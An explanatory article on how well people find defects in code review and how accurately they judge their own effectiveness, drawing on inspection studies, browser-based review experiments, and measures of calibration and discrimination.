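# How well people find errors when they review code, and how well they judge their own ability to do it

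## How can a reviewer's ability, and the reviewer's belief about it, be measured?

Code review means reading a program, or a change to one, to find errors before anyone uses it. Many software teams accept a change only after someone other than its author has read and approved it. Michael Fagan of IBM described the formal version, called inspection, in 1976. In an inspection, assigned readers go through the code, often with a checklist, and write down the defects they find. A defect, or bug, is an error in the code that makes it behave wrongly on some input. Reviewers now also approve programs written by AI systems, which has revived interest in how well people review code.

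Researchers have measured how many of a program's defects reviewers find and how many they think they have found. The belief matters because reviewers use it to decide when to stop reading. A reviewer who knows a review went badly can reread the code or pass it to a colleague, but one who wrongly thinks it went well approves the program.

### A bug that is easy to overlook

The Python function below should take two lists and return the elements they share, in sorted order and without repeats.

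```python
def common(a, b):
    """Give the shared elements of a and b, sorted, no repeats."""
    shared = list(set(a).intersection(b))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

ChatGPT wrote the original, which Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) discuss in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*. A reviewer will probably look for a line that meets each requirement in the description. The line with "intersection" finds the shared elements, and the next line sorts them. The last line passes the result through a set, Python's type for collections without repeats, so it seems to remove any repeats. Each requirement has a matching line, but the function is wrong because a set keeps no order, so the last line can undo the sorting.

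Running the function may not help. It correctly returns [2, 3] for [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2]. Python arranges whole numbers in a small set by their remainder after division by eight, so numbers below eight happen to come out sorted. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) gives the same function as an example of faulty code that passes tests too short to expose the bug. Liu and colleagues exposed it by passing [6, 8, 1] as both lists, which returns [8, 1, 6] in the usual version of Python. To catch the bug, a reviewer has to remember how sets behave when reading the last line, or happen to try a large enough number. Whether or not reviewers catch it, they approve or reject the code with some level of confidence in that decision.

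### Knowing what there is to find

In ordinary work nobody knows how many defects the code contains, so a reviewer who reports six may have found all of them or a tenth of them. In *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests*, Wagner, Jürjens and colleagues (2017) studied software mainly from the telecommunications company O2 Germany and used the combined number of defects found by all techniques as the total. This count omits bugs that every technique missed, so it makes each technique look more effective than it is.

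Another way is to estimate the total number of defects from the overlap between two readers' findings. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999) explain this method, which biologists invented for counting wild animals, in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*. Suppose the first reader finds 10 defects, the second finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The second reader found 4 of the first reader's 10, or 40%. If the second reader also found 40% of all the defects, the total is 20, because 8 is 40% of 20. The general formula is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap. The method assumes that the readers find defects independently. If both tend to find the same easy ones, the overlap grows and the estimate is too low.

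Real bugs with a known history have their own problem as a test of reviewers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) uses bugs that people found either before or after the merge, when a change joins the main program. Human reviewers catch 50% of the bugs in this collection, but that figure results from how the researchers put the collection together, so it isn't evidence of how good reviewers are.

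Most experimenters therefore plant defects themselves, known as seeded defects, or choose code whose faults they already know. El Emam and his co-authors had 30 professional developers at Bosch Telecom inspect modules of 375 to 666 lines from the company's running systems. The module's author or another experienced developer added defects of the kind that testing usually finds, but none that a compiler or similar tool would catch. When a participant reported a real bug that was not on the list of known defects, the researchers added it and rescored the other participants' reports. The final lists held 8 to 11 defects per module. Software can also seed defects by rule, for example by changing one "<" to "≤" to produce a copy with exactly one small bug.

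Silent defects are harder to find because the available automatic checks don't reveal them. Reviewers can find them only by reading, reasoning or further testing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave participants a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself on request, and arranged for it to deliver such defects. In one task, the agent's function for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and the checks still passed. The share of participants who fixed the silent defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so any detection rate depends heavily on which defects the experimenters picked.

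Researchers don't need to seed errors themselves if they use benchmark code, which consists of short programming problems with known correct answers. They made these problems to test AI models and then reused them in studies of people. The best-known collection, OpenAI's HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a function's name and inputs, a description and hidden tests (*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, 2026). The function above is an attempt at problem 58. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) paired each of 26 HumanEval functions with one correct and one incorrect assertion. An assertion here is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it is not. Participants had to assume that the function was right and judge the assertion. Even known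 answers need checking, since Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions when they raised the number of tests per problem from about 10 to about 764.

### What such code leaves out

Many benchmark functions are only a few lines long, whereas a real review often covers changes to several files. Reviewers tend to pay less attention to the later parts, according to the research that *Does Order Matter?* (2026) summarises.

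Benchmark problems also lack the context of real work. They state what the function should do, usually with worked examples, while a reviewer at work may have to know this already. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) lists bugs that nobody could infer from the code alone. One program divides an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days, although the industry uses the actual number of days. Another calls for aircraft maintenance only when both flying hours and flight cycles have passed their limits, although either should be enough.

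Experiments also tend to have lower stakes and more bugs than real work, and these differences probably bias results in opposite directions. A participant in Dissanayake's experiment said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort, which would make people look worse than they are at work. But half of Kaufman and Murali's assertions were wrong, while *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports that recent AI models err on only 3% to 12% of a sample of HumanEval problems, even under the enlarged set of tests. People who expect bugs look harder. Another of Dissanayake's participants, after learning that one solution had failed, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked the rest more thoroughly. Nobody can correct a laboratory figure for both effects at once, so it is safer to use it to compare conditions than to predict how reviewers will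 perform in a particular office.

Seeding studies also leave out most of what reviewers say in practice. *Does Order Matter?* cites a finding that 75% of the defects identified in review concern how easy the code is to change later. Pointing these out may be valuable, but they are not bugs in the sense used here.

### Detection and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of defects, or of faulty items, that a reviewer identifies. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly calls faulty. Neither rate alone is a good measure of ability, because a reviewer can get a detection rate of 100% by rejecting everything, or a false alarm rate of zero by approving everything.

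The two rates become informative together. Kaufman and Murali's participants recognised 49% of the incorrect assertions and rejected 26% of the correct ones. Someone who tossed a coin would have about the same detection rate, 50%, but would also reject half of the correct assertions. The participants did know something, then, though not a great deal. Psychologists often combine the rates into one number called d′ ("d-prime"), as Fleming and Lau explain in *How to measure metacognition* (2014):

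d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell faulty items from correct ones. Catching 84% of the faulty items with 16% false alarms gives a d′ of 2. The rates for the assertions give a d′ of about 0.6.

At a given false alarm rate, the rarer bugs are, the larger the share of rejections that are wrong. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers that had to explain their verdicts and propose fixes let through 0.8% of buggy programs but rejected 16% of correct ones. If 10 programs in 100 were buggy, reviewers with those error rates would correctly reject about 10 programs and wrongly reject about 14.

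In an inspection, readers list the defects they find. There is no natural count of the correct places they could have wrongly flagged, so researchers usually report the number of false entries rather than a rate. At Bosch there were very few. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, a list shows whether the reader found the actual bug. Someone who rejects the function above because it has no error messages has not found the bug, but their verdict would count as a success.

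### Asking reviewers what they believe

The simplest question to ask reviewers after an inspection is what share of the defects they think they found. El Emam and colleagues define this self-estimate with the example of a reviewer who has found 15 defects and thinks they are 75% of the total, which implies 20 defects in total and 5 still in the code. If there were really 25, the reviewer has found only 60%. They calculate the estimate's relative error as the estimated total minus the true total, divided by the true total. In this example it is (20 − 25) / 25, or −20%. A negative value means that the reviewer was too optimistic.

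A researcher can also ask reviewers for the probability that an error remains. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, Panko (2008) asked students who had just built a spreadsheet how likely it was that they had made a mistake. A single answer cannot be proved wrong, because someone who says 20% may be the one in five who made a mistake. Panko therefore compared the average answer with the share of spreadsheets that contained errors.

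Many recent studies have reviewers rate their item confidence, which is how sure they are of one verdict on one piece of code. Kaufman and Murali used a scale from 0 to 5. Dissanayake and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5, and asked separately how thoroughly participants had checked the agent's work.

The remaining approach is comparison. Panko's students also estimated how many of the others had made errors, which shows whether people think they are better than average. In *Why We Misjudge Our Own Effectiveness at Finding Software Bugs*, participants applied two testing techniques and one form of code review to three programs, and the researchers checked whether the technique each person thought most effective had worked best.

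Rating scales need the most care, because there is no agreed frequency with which a person who rates their confidence 4 out of 5 should be right. Spreadsheet developers in an earlier experiment called themselves "quite confident", but Panko points out that this was a 4 on a five-point scale and perhaps meant only moderate confidence. Fleming and Lau note that a stated probability of 0.7 can be compared with the facts, unlike a rating of 4. One person's 4 may also differ from another's. In the experiment with the coding agent, participants gave higher thoroughness ratings on tasks where they spent longer than was usual for them, but those who gave high ratings in general had not checked more than the rest. Whatever people mean by a 4, ratings can still show whether their confidence rises when their verdict is right. If they give a 4 as readily to their mistakes as to their successes, the rating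 is useless as a warning.

All of this concerns how people judge a review they have just done. The phrase "their own code reviews" can also mean reviews of code that the reviewer wrote, which raises the question of whether people overlook their own errors. Both questions belong to the subject. Panko's students come close to combining them, since they judged the correctness of their own work.

### Calibration and discrimination

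Calibration means that a reviewer's stated confidence matches how often the reviewer is right. Discrimination means that the reviewer is more confident in right verdicts than in wrong ones, whatever their average confidence. A reviewer can easily have one without the other. Suppose Anna reviews ten programs and says each time how likely her verdict is to be right.

| Anna's reviews | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
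|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Confidence | 50% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Anna's confidence averages 60% and six of her ten verdicts are right, so on average she is well calibrated. But her average confidence is the same for right and wrong verdicts, so she can estimate how many are wrong but can't tell which ones.

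Ben gets the same programs right and wrong. His figures follow an example of Fleming and Lau's.

| Ben's reviews | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Confidence | 90% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |

Ben's confidence averages 86%, but he is right only 60% of the time, so he is overconfident, meaning that he believes he performs better than he does. Yet he is more confident in every correct verdict than in any wrong one. A manager who noticed this could catch all four of his mistakes by having a colleague repeat every review he rated below 85%, but no such rule works for Anna.

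A single score can hide the difference. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Anna scores 0.246 and Ben 0.262, but for opposite reasons. Both scores are close to the 0.25 that anyone would get by saying "50%" every time.

Discrimination also depends on how good the reviewer is at the task. Someone who guesses every verdict cannot tell the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, so weak discrimination on very hard code need not mean poor self-knowledge. Measuring discrimination also takes many verdicts from the same person. A self-estimate after one inspection is a single number, and Fleming and Lau point out that one rating is not enough to separate calibration from discrimination. Inspection studies have mostly asked for that single number, while studies of AI-written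 code have mostly asked for confidence in each verdict. This is one reason the experiments seem to disagree about how well reviewers judge themselves.

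## How many of the errors do people find?

Surveys of the older inspection studies give very different averages. *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) reports that inspections found a mean of 34% of defects and a median of 30%, with results ranging from 8.5% to 92.7%. Another average, 57% of the defects in code and design documents, probably comes from *Using simulation to build inspection efficiency benchmarks for development projects*, in which Briand, El Emam and colleagues built a benchmark from most of the inspection data published by then.

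The two averages measure different things. Wagner included every kind of reading for defects, in requirements, designs or code, and did not separate individuals from teams. He also gave each published figure the same weight, although some came from a single experiment and others were already averages. Briand and colleagues define effectiveness as the chance that people find a given defect at some point during a project phase. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) note in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* that inspection teams usually had four to six members, so the 57% figure is probably for teams.

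Team size alone could explain the gap. Suppose each reader finds 30% of the defects, independently of the others. Two readers would both miss 49% of the defects (0.7 × 0.7), so together they would find 51%. Three readers would find 66%.

In practice, the benefit of extra readers is hard to demonstrate. Porter and colleagues randomly varied the team size in 88 inspections of code for a compiler at Lucent Technologies. One, two or four people read each piece of code, in one or two sessions. The number of defects found per thousand lines did not differ significantly between these arrangements, although the researchers stopped using single sessions with one reader because they were ineffective. This is only weak evidence against larger teams, because the comparison assumes that every piece of code had the same density of defects. The researchers also could not estimate the true totals from the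 overlap between readers, because two readers often found no defects in common, which makes the formula divide by zero.

Only 13% of the points those readers noted while reading alone turned out to be real defects. At the meetings that followed, 60% of the points concerned style or readability, and another 22% led to no change.

Both averages come from inspections. Most organisations have since replaced the inspection meeting with lighter reviews, in which colleagues comment on a change online and in their own time. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) points out that findings about inspections may not apply to these reviews. Newer experiments imitate the lighter reviews by having volunteers, most of them working developers, read a short change to a Java program in a browser and comment on it. The detection rate in these experiments is usually the share of participants who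 found one particular flaw, rather than the share of all flaws that one participant found.

### The kind of defect

Some defects are much easier to find than others. Wagner knew of only one study that broke down the results of code reading by type of defect, an experiment by Basili and Selby. The participants who read the code caught 71% of the faulty calculations and 65% of the faulty starting values, but only 21% of the errors in handling data.

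Those defects differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues compared two flaws with the same cause, each in its own version of the code. Both versions used whatever the user typed without checking it. The 146 participants reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays, without knowing that the experiment was about security.

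Eighty participants saw code that pasted the employee's ID straight into a database command. Anyone who types `' or '1'='1` instead of an ID makes the search condition true for every employee. Programmers know this attack, SQL injection, from textbooks. The other 66 participants saw code that multiplied the number of extra days of holiday an employee wanted to buy by a price, without checking that the number was positive. An employee who "buys" minus five days receives money.

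Of the 80 participants who reviewed the code with the SQL injection flaw, 52 (65%) found it, but only 14 of the other 66 (21%) noticed the unchecked number in theirs. Braz and colleagues call the first flaw seven times more likely to be found, but seven is the ratio of the odds, and the rates differ by a factor of three. The two groups did about equally well on an ordinary bug that both versions contained, so the second group was not simply less careful. A reviewer can recognise SQL injection from the line of code itself, but to find the unchecked number, they have to work out what an attacker could do with a negative value.

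The researchers then told everyone that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. This time, 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection and 7 of the remaining 52 found the unchecked number. In total, 60 of the 146 participants never found their flaw, even though they knew there was one and the code fits on a few screens. Eight of those who missed the unchecked number had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

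No comparison group reread the code without a warning, so some of the improvement could be due to the second reading alone. The effect of rereading was probably small, since nobody who had missed the ordinary bug the first time reported it the second time. But people who have just heard about a vulnerability may not bother to report anything else.

### Whether the reviewer is looking for it

In the follow-up experiment, Braz and colleagues avoided this problem by giving different instructions to different people from the start. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code that registered users on a website. When the program failed to save a new user, it wrote the user's details, including password data, into a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. One group received no special instructions. The rest learned that the researchers were interested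 in security. Some of them also had to work through a checklist, which had either 22 general questions or 7 questions that all applied to this code.

| Instructions | Participants | Found the leak into the log | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
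| Same, with tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

One sentence of instruction raised the share of reviewers who found the leak from 3% to 46%. So roughly four in ten of those who missed it without the instruction could probably have found it but were paying attention to something else. Several said they had been reading for structure and readability. The only person who found the leak without the instruction worked at a bank that warns its staff about sensitive data in logs.

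The checklists did not help significantly, although with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The participants' comments suggest why even a tailored checklist helped so little. A question about password protection directs a reviewer to the right line, but a reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is weak will still approve it. One participant did so because they thought MD5 was a good choice. A few others read the checklist only after the review or ignored it.

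Telling reviewers to look for security problems may also make them raise more false alarms or miss more bugs of other kinds. Braz and colleagues did not measure these effects, because they scored only whether people found the two flaws. An instruction helps only with the kinds of defect that someone thought to name.

A colleague's comment can also affect what a reviewer looks for. In most review software, reviewers see what others have already written. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) expected that someone who had just read about one bug would look for more of the same kind and miss the rest. Their 85 developers each reviewed one of two code changes, and each change had three bugs. Some bugs made the program crash when a value was missing. The others were corner cases, in which the program gives a wrong result for an unusual input. About half of the participants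 saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one of the bugs, which left two to find.

| Subject of the comment | Bug still to find | Found by those who saw the comment | Found by those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing value | Another missing value | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| Missing value | Corner case | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Corner case | Another corner case | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Corner case | Missing value | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

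Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind people of bugs they would otherwise forget and do not distract them from others. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain, because in both changes the reviewers who had seen the comment did slightly worse at finding the other type of bug. With about 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

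The right-hand column also shows that even missing-value bugs are too broad a category to have a single detection rate. Without any comment, 2 of 17 people found the missing-value bug in one change and 16 of 25 found the one in the other. The bug that nearly everyone missed involved a value passed in by another part of the program. Developers tend to assume that the other part has already checked such a value, so they don't check it themselves.

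### Order of reading and time spent

Reviewers also have to decide what to read first. A change often includes tests, which are code that runs the program and checks its results. Some developers recommend reading the tests first because they show what the program should do. Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, tried this with 92 developers and two changes to an open-source project, one with four bugs and the other with five. One group saw the tests first and another saw the program first, but both could switch between the two. A third group saw only the program.

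Whether people read the tests or the program first made no significant difference to how many bugs they found in the program. They found 28% when they started with the tests, 33% when they started with the program and 28% when they saw only the program. These are shares of all the planted bugs, as in the inspection studies, and they happen to be close to Wagner's median. But those who read the tests first found 40% of the bugs in the tests, against 17% for those who read them second. They also noticed only 8% of the places where the program would be hard to maintain, while the other groups noticed about 20%. Changing the order seems to have shifted the reviewers' attention without increasing it. One developer in the researchers' survey admitted to becoming less careful as a review goes on, and preferred to leave the tests until last for that reason.

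These reviews were quick, averaging five and a half to seven minutes. Porter's inspectors had up to two hours for 300 lines, and according to Wagner the older literature recommends reading about one page an hour. There is some evidence that people who take longer find more. In the experiment on the order of reading, participants who took longer found more bugs in the tests. In the experiment with the comments, they were more likely to find the second corner case. Participants in *Less is More* who took longer were more likely to notice the leak into the log, but not significantly more likely to notice MD5. This makes sense if noticing the leak requires tracing what ends up in the log, whereas anyone who knows about MD5 can see it at once. In the experiment on SQL injection and the unchecked number, time made no significant difference.

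However, none of these researchers set how long people spent reviewing. Conscientious participants may both read longer and find more, and writing a comment about a bug also takes time. So we can't infer from the correlations how many more defects the same person would find in an extra ten minutes. Similarly, interruptions went with poorer results for the log leak and one of the missing-value bugs, but may not have caused them.

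### Experience

Years of experience had little to do with finding bugs. In both experiments by Braz and colleagues, neither years as a professional developer nor years of using Java predicted who found the flaws once the researchers had allowed for other differences. In the experiment on the order of reading, more experienced professionals noticed fewer maintenance problems in the program. Spadini and his co-authors suspect that these professionals were concentrating on bugs, but the group did not find significantly more of them.

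More specific habits were somewhat better predictors. People who reviewed code often were more likely to find the security flaw in the holiday software, as were people who said they think about vulnerabilities when writing code. Those who spotted the SQL injection also tended to have taken security courses or to keep up with the subject. But in the follow-up, frequent reviewers did not show the same advantage, and people who think about vulnerabilities were more likely to find the log leak but not the MD5 flaw. Each analysis covered around twenty characteristics of the participants and their reviews, so one or two could look important by chance.

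Reviewers may also need different instructions depending on their experience. The dissertation *The Impact of Background and Experience on Software Inspections* mentions early signs that very detailed instructions made experienced inspectors find fewer defects, while beginners needed the detail to find more. If so, an average over both groups would hide two opposite effects.

Having met the particular problem before seems to matter most. The bank employee recognised the log leak because of warnings at work, and many of those who found MD5 already knew that it was broken. Years of writing other kinds of software would not have taught them this. For a manager choosing a reviewer, it is probably more useful to know what someone has worked on than how long they have worked.

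### Why no single figure will do

In the four browser experiments, the share of participants who found a given flaw ranged from 3% for the log leak to 82% for one of the corner cases. The participants had similar backgrounds and read similar amounts of Java in similar software, so differences in general ability can't explain much of this range. The range was nearly as wide for the silent defects in Dissanayake's experiment with a coding agent.

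In real projects, the bugs that remain after review are not a random sample. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* offers a hint of this, though from AI reviewers rather than people. The best one caught 79.6% of the bugs that the benchmark's human reviewers had found before the merge, but only 64.2% of those that people had found afterwards. Bugs that get past people may therefore be harder to find in general, and a second reviewer shouldn't expect to match the first one's success rate.

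The same reviewers can have very different average detection rates depending on the mix of defects. Before the warning, Braz's participants caught 65% of SQL injections and 21% of unchecked numbers. At those rates, reviewers would find 56% of the flaws in a program where 80% are SQL injections and the rest are unchecked numbers, and 30% if the proportions were reversed. These figures almost exactly match the two averages from the old literature. A detection rate for "human code review" means little unless it is reported with the kinds of defects, how many people read the code and what they were looking for.

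## Do reviewers know what share of the defects they found?

Detection rates vary so much with the code and its bugs that reviewers cannot use a typical rate to estimate how many defects they have missed. They have to judge this from the review itself. Two experiments with professional programmers offer some evidence that people do this well, though less than their main results suggest.

### Estimates that were informative but too high

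In 1984, Basili and Selby had 32 programmers from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation, who wrote ground software for satellites, each check three programs using a different technique on each (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, 1985). The programs had 147 to 365 lines and 7 to 12 faults each. For code reading, the programmers worked out what each small part of the program did, used that to describe the whole program, and compared their description with the specification. For functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification and ran the program without seeing its code. For structural testing, they chose inputs that together ran every statement in the code, and only then received the specification and looked for wrong outputs.

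After each session, the programmers estimated what percentage of the faults they had found. Those who had found more tended to give higher estimates. The correlation between the estimated and actual percentages was 0.57 overall, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.79 for code reading and 0.57 for structural testing, while functional testers' estimates had no significant relationship with their results.

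But a correlation does not show whether everyone's estimates are off by the same amount. If three reviewers find 20%, 40% and 60% of the faults and claim 45%, 65% and 85%, the correlation is perfect although each claim is 25 points too high. The programmers overestimated by about that much. On average, they thought they had found 75% of the faults when they had found 50%. Basili and Selby list both averages in a table but do not comment on the gap.

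The averages combine all three techniques, so the code readers may have judged themselves more accurately than the averages suggest. They found about 16 percentage points more of the defects than the testers did, or roughly 60%. If they had also claimed 60%, the testers must have claimed 82% on average while finding about 45%. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the readers overestimated themselves too.

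A manager who knew about the bias could correct for programmers' overestimates. The published averages, spreads and correlation imply that a programmer who claimed to have found 90% of the faults had typically found about 60%, and one who claimed 50% had typically found about a third. Even these corrected figures would typically be off by about 23 points, so they would give only a rough idea of how many faults were left.

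The difference between readers and testers makes sense, because someone who reads a program sees all of it and may notice which parts they did not understand. A functional tester never sees the code, so they can't tell which parts their inputs didn't run. Testers also overlooked about 30% of the faults that their own tests had made visible in the output.

### Estimates that were right on average

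El Emam and colleagues cited the NASA correlations as evidence that code readers "could estimate quite accurately their own effectiveness", but did not mention the gap between the averages. Their experiment with 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom tested whether a company could use such estimates to decide when to inspect code again.

The engineers, who were new to formal inspection, first had a lesson on it. Each then read one module alone, using a one-page checklist of 27 questions, such as whether every loop ends correctly and whether a calculation could divide by zero. Before discussing the code with a colleague, they wrote down what percentage of its defects they thought they had found.

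As in the first section, the relative error compares the total number of defects implied by this percentage with the true total. It is negative when the engineer was too optimistic. The median relative error at Bosch was zero.

The median error was zero because optimistic and pessimistic errors balanced, but a quarter of the engineers had errors of −25% or lower, and another quarter had errors of +21% or higher. The table shows what those errors would mean for engineers who had each found 5 of 10 defects.

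| Relative error | Share they think they found | Defects they think are left | Defects really left |
|---|---|---|---|
| −25% | 67% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| +21% | 41% | 7.1 | 5 |

An engineer with an error of −25% would underestimate the number of remaining defects by half. The relative error looks smaller because it is the mistake as a share of all the defects, including those the engineer has already found. In an appendix, El Emam and his co-authors point out that studies of other estimation methods have the same weakness.

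The median also doesn't show that engineers who did well knew it. If every engineer had an even chance of finding each of ten defects, and all of them answered "50%" without thinking about how the review went, the median error would be zero. The middle half of the errors would run from −20% to +20%, only because some engineers were luckier than others. That is close to the range at Bosch. The Bosch engineers may have judged their reviews better than this, but El Emam and colleagues do not report whether those who found more defects also gave higher estimates.

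Like Ben in the first section, the NASA programmers were too confident, but they gave higher estimates when they had found a larger share of the defects. The Bosch engineers' estimates were right on average, like Anna's, but we don't know whether the engineers gave higher estimates for better reviews.

### Deciding whether to read the code again

An estimate with a large error can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a company wants its inspections to find at least 80% of the defects. One reader finds 15 and estimates that these are 75% of the total, which implies 20 defects. Colleagues find 3 more, so the team seems to have found 18 of 20, or 90%, and the code passes. If the true total is 25, they have found only 72% and should have read the code again. But if the company had required only 70%, passing the code would have been correct.

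El Emam and colleagues tried a wide range of such requirements, some for the share of defects found and some for the number left per thousand lines. For each, they compared decisions based on the engineers' estimates with decisions based on the true totals. They then checked whether using the estimates worked better than Bosch's usual practice of almost never inspecting code twice.

Decisions based on the estimates were hardly ever worse than never reinspecting, and under strict requirements they were far better. But never reinspecting is a weak baseline under a strict requirement, because nearly every module needs another inspection. If never reinspecting is right in 1 of 30 cases and the estimates are right in all 30, the estimates score a 29-fold improvement. Always reinspecting, which requires no estimates, would be right in the other 29 cases and score a 28-fold improvement.

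The imaginary engineers who all answer "50%" would also do well on this test. They would send all the code back whenever the company required more than 50%, which would usually be right, and pass everything whenever it required less, as the company already did. So the result shows that estimates with no overall bias are useful for setting a general policy, but not that they identify which particular reviews went badly.

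Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, repeat the finding of a zero median but warn that a decision based only on a reviewer's opinion is not transparent to others. They tested an alternative that estimates the number of missed defects from the overlap in what different reviewers found, but it was inaccurate with fewer than four reviewers.

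Reviewers at work also have reasons to misstate their estimates. The Bosch engineers gave theirs in a training session, where no release depended on them. El Emam and his co-authors acknowledge that a team behind schedule might exaggerate its success to get the code approved. They suggest holding people accountable for their estimates, because a study of cost estimates found that they were more accurate when the estimators were held accountable.

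### Which technique worked best?

Reviewers often have to choose how to check a program, and may rely on what they remember working before. The NASA programmers preferred functional testing because they thought it was the most effective technique, but they had found more faults by reading the code.

Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues (2020), in *On (Mis)perceptions of testing effectiveness*, studied this kind of judgement with final-year computing students in Madrid. The students learned code reading and two kinds of testing. Equivalence partitioning involves dividing the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and testing examples from each. Branch testing involves choosing inputs that make every decision in the code go each way. Over three weekly sessions, the students used each technique once, each time on a different C program of 215 to 239 lines. Each program had seven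 planted faults, although in one version of one program a fault hid another. At the end, the students answered the question "Using which technique did you detect most defects?"

Of the 23 students who answered, 11 were wrong about which of three techniques had helped them find the largest share of the faults. Guessing would make about two thirds of the answers wrong, so the students did somewhat better than chance, but with so few students the difference could be luck. Those who were wrong had found a smaller share of the faults with the technique they named than with their best one. The difference averaged 31 percentage points and ranged from 2 to 86. Averaged over all 23 students, including those who were right, it was 15 points.

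The comparison was not quite fair to the students. For the two testing techniques, Vegas and colleagues counted the faults that each student's own tests could expose. But the students had run only tests that the researchers supplied, so they never saw how well their own worked.

The researchers removed this problem in a replication the following year, when students ran the tests they had written. Each program now had six faults, some of which one of the two testing techniques could not detect. Again about half of the students, 19 of 37, were wrong about which technique had worked better for them. The technique those 19 named was on average 25 points less effective than their best one, and the average loss across all 37 students was 13 points. In 13 of the 19 cases, however, the mistake was understandable, because the technique they named had found only one fault fewer than the other.

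The 13 to 15 points are also a poor guide to what a company would lose by letting people choose their own technique. Each student used each technique once, on one program. A student may have done best with a technique because it suited them, because that program was easier, or because they were lucky that day. Only the first would help them on the next program.

In the replication, students also said which technique they thought they had applied best, liked best and found easiest. Their answer about effectiveness matched the technique they thought they had applied best much more closely than their actual results. Vegas and colleagues conclude that people may judge a technique by how well they think they applied it. A student could apply equivalence partitioning correctly and still miss faults it isn't good at exposing.

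The students were better at saying which program they had found the most faults in than which technique they had used to find the most. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their answers scored 0.40 for programs and 0.19 for techniques. Each student had used each technique on exactly one program, so the two questions were equivalent. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the students remembered roughly where they had found the most faults but did not use that memory when asked about techniques.

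### Do the weakest reviewers overestimate themselves most?

The Dunning–Kruger effect is a well-known claim in psychology that the least skilled people overestimate themselves most because they also lack the skill to notice their mistakes. This could plausibly happen in code review. One participant in Braz's experiment thought MD5 was a good choice, so they had no reason to suspect that they had missed anything.

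The usual evidence comes from ranking people by their score on a task, dividing them into four equal groups and comparing each group's score with what its members thought they had scored. Chance alone can produce the expected pattern. The imaginary engineers from the earlier example all have an even chance of finding each of ten defects, so they are equally skilled, but some find more than others by luck. Dividing them by their results gives the groups in this table.

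| Group | Average share found | Error if everyone claims 50% | Error if everyone claims 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 30% | 20 points too high | 45 points too high |
| Second quarter | 45% | 5 points too high | 30 points too high |
| Third quarter | 55% | 5 points too low | 20 points too high |
| Highest quarter | 70% | 20 points too low | 5 points too high |

Regression towards the mean makes the last column look like a clear case of the Dunning–Kruger effect. The lowest group greatly overestimates itself and the highest group is nearly right, although everyone has the same ability and the same belief about it. On another program, different people would be in the lowest group.

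The same pattern appears in the NASA experiment. The figures from Basili and Selby imply that a programmer who found 20% of the faults typically claimed about 60%, while one who found 80% claimed about 90%. The first overestimated by about 40 points and the second by about 10. But we can't tell how much of this difference came from a lack of skill and how much from bad luck with a particular program. Also, a programmer who found 80% could not have overestimated by more than 20 points.

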